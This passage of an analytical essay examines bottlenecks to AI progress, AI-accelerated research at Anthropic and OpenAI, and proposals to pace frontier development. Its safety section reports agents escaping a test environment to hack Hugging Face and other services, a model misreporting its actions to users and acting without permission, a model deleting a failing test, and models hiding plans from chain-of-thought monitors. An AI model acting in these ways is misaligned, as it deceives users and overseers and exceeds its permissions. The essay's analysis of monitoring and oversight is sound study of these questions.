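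One reply to the argument is that researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.) estimates that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on chips grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make a given amount of computing power go three times as far. Multiplied together, these gains raise "effective" computing power about 11-fold a year. If spending stopped growing, the other two would still raise it 4.5-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take about 18 months instead of just under a year.

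This calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving just as quickly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing computing power, partly because researchers need chips for their experiments. If algorithmic gains fell from 3-fold to 1.7-fold a year, a tenfold increase would take about two and a half years.

The second reply is that AI revenue keeps exceeding expectations. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2024 and again in 2025. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off* reports that sales at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% in the year to September 2026, compared with the 44% analysts expected. Spending has also beaten forecasts. Between January and July, Wall Street raised its forecast of AI capital spending in 2026 from about $485 billion to $730 billion, according to The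 Next Web (2026).

But a one-off surprise would make little difference, because when spending grows 70% a year, doubling the amount companies can afford postpones the limit by only 16 months. For the limit to keep receding, revenue would have to keep growing about as fast as spending. Anthropic's revenue has done so, but the five large companies' cash flow has grown much more slowly. The forecast of a slowdown is therefore more reliable than its predicted date. Strong revenue could move the date by a few years, and even in a slowdown, chips would continue to accumulate while researchers worked on other obstacles.

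### When human text runs out

Pretraining also needs text. A common rule of thumb for the calculations needed to train a model is

C ≈ 6ND

Developers get the most from a given number of calculations, C, by increasing the number of weights, N, and the number of training tokens, D, at the same rate. If C grows fivefold a year, D has to grow by the square root of five, or about 2.2-fold a year and 25-fold in four years. People don't write new text nearly that fast. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developers could run out of suitable text within this decade, though images, audio and especially video may last longer.

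Models can write new training text, but training each model on the raw output of the last one eventually makes the models worse. Developers get better results if they first use extra computing power to improve the output. For example, a model might attempt a problem 100 times, and the developers would keep only the best answer. They would then train the next model to give an answer that good on its first attempt, and repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in a similar way, by searching ahead for better moves and learning to choose them without the search.

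Simulation is another source of data. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned from a very large set of tasks that a program generated. Agents also produce data as they work, and a company with millions of users can collect a lot of it. All these methods turn computing power into data, so Genewein and colleagues think a shortage of data may prove "a friction but not a fundamental blocker". As a further reason for optimism, Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most improvements in algorithms let models learn more from the same data.

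Synthetic data is most useful where a program can check the output, so running out of human-written text should matter least in mathematics and coding, and most in work that depends on judgment.

### DeepMind's list of bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues describe seven possible bottlenecks between AGI and superintelligence, and what might counter each. Most of these bottlenecks could also delay AGI itself.

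| Bottleneck | What could counter it |
|---|---|
| Too little good data | Synthetic data, simulation, agents' own experience |
| Demand for money, chips and energy grows too fast | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency, more construction |
| Today's neural networks are not enough | Extensions of current methods, or new ones |
| Research gets harder | AI that makes research more efficient |
| AI can't form concepts that people don't already have | Many AI systems working together, learning through interaction |
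| Nobody can evaluate very capable systems well or fast enough | AI that helps to create tests and give feedback |
| Governments or the public force a slowdown | Economic, political and international competition |

They don't rank the seven, and they call the importance of each an open research question. They do seem less worried about some than others, and suggest that the growing difficulty of research may be only a minor friction. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, but a company with capable artificial researchers could run 18 times as many of them within weeks. They consider a crisis in evaluation a serious possibility. Money could be a marginal problem if new ideas drive progress, or a major one if progress depends on scale alone.

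Several remedies in the table rely on AI that is already good at research. That is reasonable for a study of what happens after AGI, but it makes the table less reassuring about the years before AGI.

### Which shortages have slowed companies?

Chips and data-centre capacity are the limits most clearly documented as holding back specific companies in 2026. TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more AI chips, according to a report by The Information that Maruccia summarises. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that its most advanced production lines could meet only about a third of demand.

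A shortage of computing power has held back Microsoft's cloud business for years. In July 2026 the company told investors it expected to spend more than $50 billion on AI infrastructure in the following quarter. It spent $45.2 billion on capital projects, and its head of investor relations blamed the shortfall on late deliveries of computing capacity from other companies. He did not say whether those suppliers were waiting for chips, power or buildings. Azure still grew faster than analysts expected, and the delay is little evidence of how much sooner better models might have arrived without it.

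Money has not yet constrained the largest spenders. Meta raised the low end of its 2026 spending forecast to $135 billion even after its free cash flow turned negative. Its shares fell about 7% the next day, and a few more drops like that could change its plans. The exhaustion of human-written text and the slowdown around 2030 are still predictions.

Leading AI developers have kept growing through the shortage by paying more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Phone makers can't match such budgets, and Samsung expects worldwide smartphone shipments to fall by more than 10% in 2026.

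## Is AI speeding up AI research, and what could stop the speed-up?

AI companies use some of their scarce chips to run agents that help develop the next models. If the agents speed up research enough, better models could come sooner even while the chip shortage continues. The most detailed outside study of whether this is happening comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

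From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

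METR's main measurement, published on 5 November, uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so in one year Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in two at the old rate. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

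METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so without AI, Anthropic would now be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. AI mostly helps Anthropic's researchers with their own projects, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work by AI would soon matter more.

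METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in the conclusion, according to METR's text as quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The finding also doesn't rule out a shortage that slows progress without preventing it.

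Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other companies a roadmap for going faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Seeing it might therefore not settle the matter.

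The public figures are uncertain too. The estimate of 1.9 varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the scores, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

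METR lists further reasons its estimate could be too high or too low, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. The AECI consists largely of checkable tasks, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen again, and the AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice. Overall, METR thinks the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or to 3.

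Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the document, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Both estimates used the same data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

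### Why OpenAI's scores have risen less

OpenAI's agents worked 11 times as many hours per researcher in October as in May, but its models' scores changed much less. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the ECI since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024 for the best models from any company. OpenAI's rate is therefore only 17% higher, while METR found a 90% acceleration at Anthropic.

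Much of this difference comes from the choice of baseline. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, which may have been unusually slow. The 14-point figure describes the whole frontier, including OpenAI's best models, in a period after reasoning models had already raised the pace. METR's estimate of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, is more comparable to OpenAI's 1.17.

An average over more than a year can also hide a recent change. Suppose OpenAI's scores rose by 14 points a year for ten months and then by 21 points a year for five. The average would be about 16.3, even though progress was 50% faster by the end. OpenAI's agent use grew most steeply in the second half of 2026, so any effect on its models may have only begun to appear.

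The two companies' indexes may not measure the same thing either. After the release of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Anthropic might optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's. It also suggested that Mythos might simply be a larger model trained with an unusually large amount of computing power, in which case the jump might not last. METR's finding on training compute counts against the second explanation, at least for the year as a whole.

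But Anthropic may really have sped up more. It had more catching up to do, and its revenue was growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold, as Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, so Anthropic could expand its research faster.

### Experiments need computing power

Neither company's agents can speed up research just by writing code, because somebody has to test whether the ideas work. The computing power used for those tests is called experiment compute. Denain and Wu, of Epoch AI, point out that the training run that produces a released model is only the last step of a long process. Before that run, a company uses chips to run experiments at various sizes, generate synthetic data and train models it never releases.

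If agents can prepare 50 experiments in a day but the company has chips for only five, the other 45 have to wait. Some of Anthropic's researchers seem to be in this position. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI, quotes one of them as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of no significant bottleneck, unless Anthropic expects to get enough extra chips.

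A formula by Ryan Greenblatt describes the trade-off. As Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, states it,

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour includes work by people and AI, and compute means the computing power a company uses for research and development. Quadrupling labour with the same compute multiplies progress by 4^0.55, or about 2.1. Quadrupling compute with the same labour multiplies it by about 1.9, and quadrupling both multiplies it by 4. To double progress with labour alone, a company needs about 3.5 times as much labour.

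The formula covers only software progress, meaning better algorithms and training methods. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power. If each source used to contribute half of all progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to become three times as fast for overall progress to become twice as fast. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to become 2.5 times as fast.

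Cotra (2026) uses this reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important, so the labour multiplier must be the square of the speed-up in software progress. If software progress is two to three times as fast, researchers have the equivalent of four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour multiplier today could be about ten.

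These estimates depend heavily on METR's starting figure. If AI has made Anthropic's overall progress 1.3 times as fast, the same method gives 2.1 to 2.6 times the labour, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. If progress is three times as fast, the method gives 16 to 25 times the labour.

### Are researchers really 12 times as productive?

Anthropic's staff report gains of about the size Cotra calculated. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. The numbers come from interviews and informal polls on Slack. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals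 doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The meaning of "12 times as productive" is also unclear, since an employee who writes code 12 times as fast could still spend just as long in meetings. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt proposes a strict test for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between having its AI systems and having employees who, without any AI, did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Greenblatt thought the claim was very unlikely to meet this test.

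People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in the value of their work. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the change in value were between 1.4 and 2 times. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, working 12 times as fast would produce about 6 to 8 times the value.

Code output suggests a smaller but still substantial gain. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity rather than quality. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that the increase still implies that coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive. His estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise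 as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with the estimate.

Greenblatt's own estimates were lower. In *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, he put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.6 times at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff now have stronger models, so his estimates don't contradict a larger gain in October. The evidence fits anything from a few-fold gain to about tenfold. If researchers are 12 times as productive but the company is advancing only twice as fast, bottlenecks elsewhere are already offsetting most of the gain.

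OpenAI's figures fit a more modest gain. Judging by how much headcount its researchers would give up to keep coding agents, the agents multiply a team's work by about 1.67. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress would then be 1.33 times as fast. With training compute growing as before, overall progress would be 1.16 to 1.22 times as fast, close to the 1.17 from OpenAI's index. The match is partly luck, because the baseline of 14 points isn't OpenAI's own past rate. But it shows that an elevenfold rise in agent hours can accompany a small rise in the pace of progress.

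### Does AI deserve 80% of the credit?

Tadepalli thinks METR's estimate overstates AI's contribution. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Suppose AI multiplies labour by four and Anthropic also multiplies its research compute by four. Progress becomes four times as fast, with labour contributing a factor of 2.1 and compute a factor of 1.9. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add, labour's share is 55% and compute's is 45%. Applying this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI leaves 44% for AI itself and 36% for compute, with the other 20% due to something else.

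METR's statement doesn't answer this, because it rules out faster growth only in the compute used to train models. A company could hold that growth steady and still give far more chips to experiments. Tadepalli's case would be stronger with figures for Anthropic's research compute, but the public report doesn't include them. Research compute was already growing during the earlier period, so it would also need to have grown faster since then.

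Additional chips may also cost Anthropic more as it uses more of them, because it has to buy them in a tight market or take them from training and paying customers. Barlark summarises Tadepalli's calculation that AI's share would reach 80% only if each doubling of research compute made additional compute about 2.5 times as expensive. Anthropic may also have been slow to move its chips. But for AI's share to be 80%, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment. In the example with four times the labour, it would have increased research compute only about 1.5-fold. Tadepalli finds this implausible for a company that thinks about its chips constantly.

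The two estimates may partly answer different questions. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had produced more ideas to test, then in one sense AI caused the whole increase, and METR may have counted it that way. But many of those ideas would have gone untested without the extra chips. METR's way of counting is reasonable for judging whether AI is speeding up research, while Tadepalli's is more useful for judging whether a chip shortage could stop the speed-up.

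### Can more thinking replace more chips?

In Greenblatt's formula, more labour always speeds up software progress. A million times as much labour would make progress about 2,000 times as fast with no extra chips. The formula is the CES function with σ, the elasticity of substitution, at exactly 1. A lower σ would cap the speed-up. The table shows how much faster software progress becomes with Greenblatt's weights and fixed research compute.

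| Labour | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 12 times | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 100 times | 1.2 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 13 | 35 |

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. The table supports this for a σ of 0.2, which could never produce such a speed-up. But values of σ from 0.5 to 2 give similar results at four times the labour, and the results differ greatly only at 100 times. Davidson therefore thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later, which he considers the most plausible form of the bottleneck argument.

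His inference also depends on the answer to Tadepalli. If Anthropic doubled both its research compute and its labour, software progress would double whatever the value of σ, because neither input would be scarce relative to the other. A twofold speed-up is therefore evidence against a strong bottleneck only to the extent that labour grew faster than compute.

Direct estimates of σ for AI research vary widely. Whitfill and Wu estimate it at 2.58 when they count all the computing power available for research, but near zero when they measure compute by how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of the best current models. As those models grow, each such experiment needs more compute, so a company with more chips may not be able to run more of them.

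Which measure is better depends on whether small experiments can find the improvements that matter. Some methods are scale-dependent, meaning they help little in small models and a lot in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A team that tested the design only on small models might reject it.

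Epoch AI thinks a handful of scale-dependent methods may account for much of the measured progress in software, and that better data may account for most of it. If so, the measured gains came partly from growing training runs and would shrink if the runs stopped growing. Davidson expects this effect to be small because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow enough in that time to distort the result much. This is a guess about how companies measure progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would test it.

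### When the feedback grows and when it fades

Cunningham and colleagues' *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps getting faster even if a company adds no more people or chips. A twofold speed-up doesn't show that AI progress has reached that point.

Cunningham and colleagues start with algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when a company can reach the same capability with half the training compute. Between 2019 and 2026, the computing time needed to match one measure of GPT-2's performance fell by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. For A to keep growing at the same percentage rate, each 1% rise in A has to bring a 1% rise in the amount researchers add to it each month. Growth speeds up if that rise is more than 1% and slows if it is less.

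A rise in A can affect later research in two ways. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms can produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research. Growth accelerates by itself when

a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage change in monthly improvements when A rises by 1% and the AI helping with research stays the same. A 1% rise in A increases AI capability by c%, and a 1% rise in capability increases monthly improvements by b%.

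In traditional industries from farming to computer chips, a is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. AI adds the second term. Suppose a and c are both 0.5. If b is 0.8, the total is 0.9, and the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency falls by about a fifth by the time algorithms are ten times as efficient. If b is 1.2, the total is 1.1, and the growth rate rises by about a quarter over the same tenfold gain.

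Bottlenecks reduce b or c. If agents can't choose good research directions, people have to, and their time limits how much research gains from better AI, so b falls. A shortage of chips for running experiments or agents also lowers b. Too little data or training compute lowers c, because better algorithms then improve the finished model less. Progress can therefore accelerate for a while and then slow as one of these inputs runs short. Even fully automated research doesn't guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, since ideas may get harder to find faster than the automated researchers improve.

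Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close AI is to the threshold. To reach it, each extra point on the ECI, a measure of AI capability, must make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. At 15% per point, research productivity doubles every 5 points, which would take a little over four months because the best models improve by 14 points a year. At 9%, it doubles every 8 points, which would take about seven months.

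This estimate dates from September, before METR's assessment. In the same informal polls that METR distrusts, Anthropic staff reported that their productivity had doubled within a few months, which sounds close to the threshold. However, if Anthropic's scores rose faster than 14 points a year, the doubling took more points than that rate implies. The 9% figure is also based on engineers' reported gains, so it could be too high for the same reason as the 12-fold figure.

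Even below the threshold, research can keep accelerating because companies are still adding chips and staff, which revenue from better models helps to pay for. But AI alone couldn't sustain that acceleration, so it would fade if the growth in chips slowed. Above the threshold, progress would keep speeding up even then, until some other input ran short.

The feedback could also be strong only in work where a computer can check the result. AI might become very good at making training code faster or raising benchmark scores without improving as quickly at other work. Algorithms would then improve rapidly without a similar speed-up in progress towards AGI. METR's figure of about twice the old pace applies to well-specified tasks, so it doesn't rule this out.

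Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could publish to narrow the uncertainty, including how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The spending figures would help test Tadepalli's argument directly. METR saw some data of this kind at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted much of it.

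## Can safety work limit the pace of development?

A company with plenty of chips and good ideas may still hold a model back because it can't tell how the model will behave. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay posted on 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki predicts that AI progress will "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". A company that can't check whether a stronger model behaves as intended has to slow down or accept more risk.

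### Why monitoring is getting harder

OpenAI relies heavily on monitors that read a reasoning model's written steps, its "chain of thought". Training grades the outcome but not the written reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. For example, a model fixing a program might write that deleting a failing test would be easier, and a monitor can catch that sentence. If training punished such sentences, the model might stop writing them but still delete the test.

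Pachocki says this method is becoming less dependable. Agents now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other agents. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing any reasoning down. Pachocki hopes new methods, such as monitors that also read a model's internal activity, will help. He refers to OpenAI's evaluations but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how fast the method is weakening.

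Pachocki's bottleneck is partly technical and partly a choice. Nobody has a fully reliable way to check a very capable model, but a company could train one anyway. Unlike a shortage of chips, poor monitoring stops training only if someone decides that the risk is too high. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, takes Pachocki to mean that companies will choose to slow down or governments will make them.

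Some safety failures also make a model worse at its job, so even a developer that cared nothing about safety would have a reason to fix them. These failures are closer to a technical limit. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

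### What happened when OpenAI paused

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and four other services, Fortune (2026) reports. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

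A second set of restrictions followed on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI moved work on Astra into more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. That rise offset about 85% of the decline.

These percentages imply that, of every 100 chips in question, about 25 were working on Astra-class models before 7 August and about 10 a week later. Of the 15 chips that left Astra, 13 went to other models, so total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI interprets this as substitution, and its researchers described finding other uses for the chips. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that this happened inside a company that wanted the restriction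 to work.

The effect on progress depends on how useful the work on other models was. If a chip working on another model contributed as much to OpenAI's progress as one working on Astra, the restriction reduced progress by about 2%. If it contributed half as much, the reduction was about 14%, and if only work on Astra counted, it was 59%. OpenAI hasn't published anything that would settle this. Experiments on weaker models can produce ideas that later help the strongest ones, but they can't fully replace training the strongest model.

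The figures also cover only one week and the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. The baseline was unusual because most of the Astra computing in the preceding weeks had gone to testing safety and security improvements. OpenAI describes a "sharp decline" in computing for reinforcement learning after 20 July but gives no percentage. The August restrictions applied to one class of models, so researchers could move to another. The July shutdown affected a service that many projects shared, leaving them fewer alternatives.

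An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that Astra's release had been "delayed a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause and partly because OpenAI then took extra time over safety. The restrictions redirected most of the computing power but still delayed the strongest model. The delay was small compared with a year's progress, since even a complete two-week halt would take up less than 4% of a year.

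### How much safety work costs

OpenAI reports that documented workweeks in safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The increase came partly from new hires and partly from researchers who moved from other work, and growth picked up after an incident in July. The 77% measures effort, so it doesn't show how much safer the models became or how much other research OpenAI gave up.

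Monitoring also uses chips. In OpenAI's new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors.

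Greenblatt's formula for software progress implies that the computing used for safety work slows progress only modestly. If monitoring increased the computing needed for all research by 20%, the same chips would do a sixth less research and software progress would be about 8% slower. Anthropic recently devoted about 6% of its research computing to safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης νέων* (2026). Moving all of that to other research would speed up software progress by only about 3%.

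Safety work can slow a company much more when everything else has to wait for it. Suppose a company takes 20 weeks to build a model and then two weeks to check it. The check takes 9% of the total time. If AI cuts the building time to four weeks and the check still takes two, the check takes a third of the total. Amdahl's law therefore supports Pachocki's use of "increasingly", if checking speeds up less than the rest of the work.

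### A waiting period before the next model

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei recommends a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

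Research would continue during the wait, but with the old model. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one, a wait of W days delays the next model by

W(1 − 1/s)

This holds as long as building the next model takes longer than the wait. The table gives the delay in days.

| Speed-up from the new model (s) | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 | 10 | 15 |
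| 2 times | 7 | 30 | 45 |
| 5 times | 11 | 48 | 72 |

The top row is probably closest to the present. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's progress became about twice as fast over a year in which the company released several models, so a single new model presumably adds much less. The wait would slow development only a little now, but much more if each model greatly sped up work on the next, which is the situation Amodei wants to prevent. The wait would also give staff time to test a model before it influenced its successor.

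Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. It accepted a longer delay when it postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that it helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems.

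Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a different limit on the same day as Amodei's second essay. According to *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, they want to cap how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raise the cap as confidence in safety grows. Companies would have to show they had suitable safeguards each time a model crossed a threshold. The two men didn't explain who would enforce this.

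OpenAI has suggested setting the thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely fragments of text. Scores are hard to compare between companies, partly because companies divide text into fragments differently. Perplexity also misses improvements from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, though they came out almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress OpenAI made in that time.

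### Will companies keep to the limits they choose?

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after further security incidents, and said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Governments compete too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

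A lead over competitors can also make it easier for a company to slow down. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic could now hold back its next models because it had the lead. Anthropic did later postpone pretraining, though nothing shows that OpenAI's decision was the reason. Mowshowitz is sceptical of promises that depend on goodwill. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence, and that a careless company could technically comply with a rule on risk reports without becoming safer.

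Better safety research could let development go faster without anyone taking more risk. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, and agents have already reduced measurable bad behaviour in small models more than experienced researchers' ideas did. Pachocki adds that advances in safety have often come with advances in capability. For example, reasoning models made chain-of-thought monitoring possible. If so, stopping all work on stronger models would also delay some of the research that could make them safe.

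A company that uses AI for safety research has to trust that research. It can test whether an agent has closed a security hole, but it's much harder to test whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has thought of. Pachocki's best argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular because more powerful AI becomes the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. Pachocki doesn't rely on automation alone. He also hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until they have common safety standards.

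David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, suspects the companies' motives. In a September post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, since their companies set the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He argued that they already had good commercial reasons for caution, because they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack and customers dislike unpredictable models. Demanding regulation first, he said, would show that they wanted regulatory capture, or rules shaped to protect them from competitors. He made the same charge against the 60-to-90-day plan, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier AI* (2026).

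Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that large companies can easily absorb the fixed cost of audits and start-ups can't. A $5 million audit would be about 0.05% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, but half the budget of a start-up with $10 million. But a rule that covered only the strongest models would spare most start-ups until they caught up with the leaders. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the new rules, which a company that only wanted protection would not ask for.

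Anthropic and OpenAI have since done some of what Sacks asked, by postponing or cancelling models without waiting for a law. But Anthropic's own 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei recommends for everyone. One would expect this if Anthropic wanted rules mainly to restrain its rivals, but also if it sincerely wanted a longer wait and adopting one alone would put it at too great a disadvantage.

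## How have bottlenecks changed forecasts, and how should they?

Forecasters knew about most of the obstacles to AGI by mid-2025. Several pushed back their dates for powerful AI that year, then brought them forward in 2026, although nobody had solved continual learning or given models dependable research judgment in between. They mostly changed their minds about how long an obstacle would last, or whether progress depended on overcoming it.

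### Ryan Greenblatt's odds: 25%, 15%, 30%

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought there was about a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research and development without people by the start of 2029, and about a 50% chance by the start of 2033. In August, after OpenAI released GPT-5, he lowered these estimates to 15% and 45% in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

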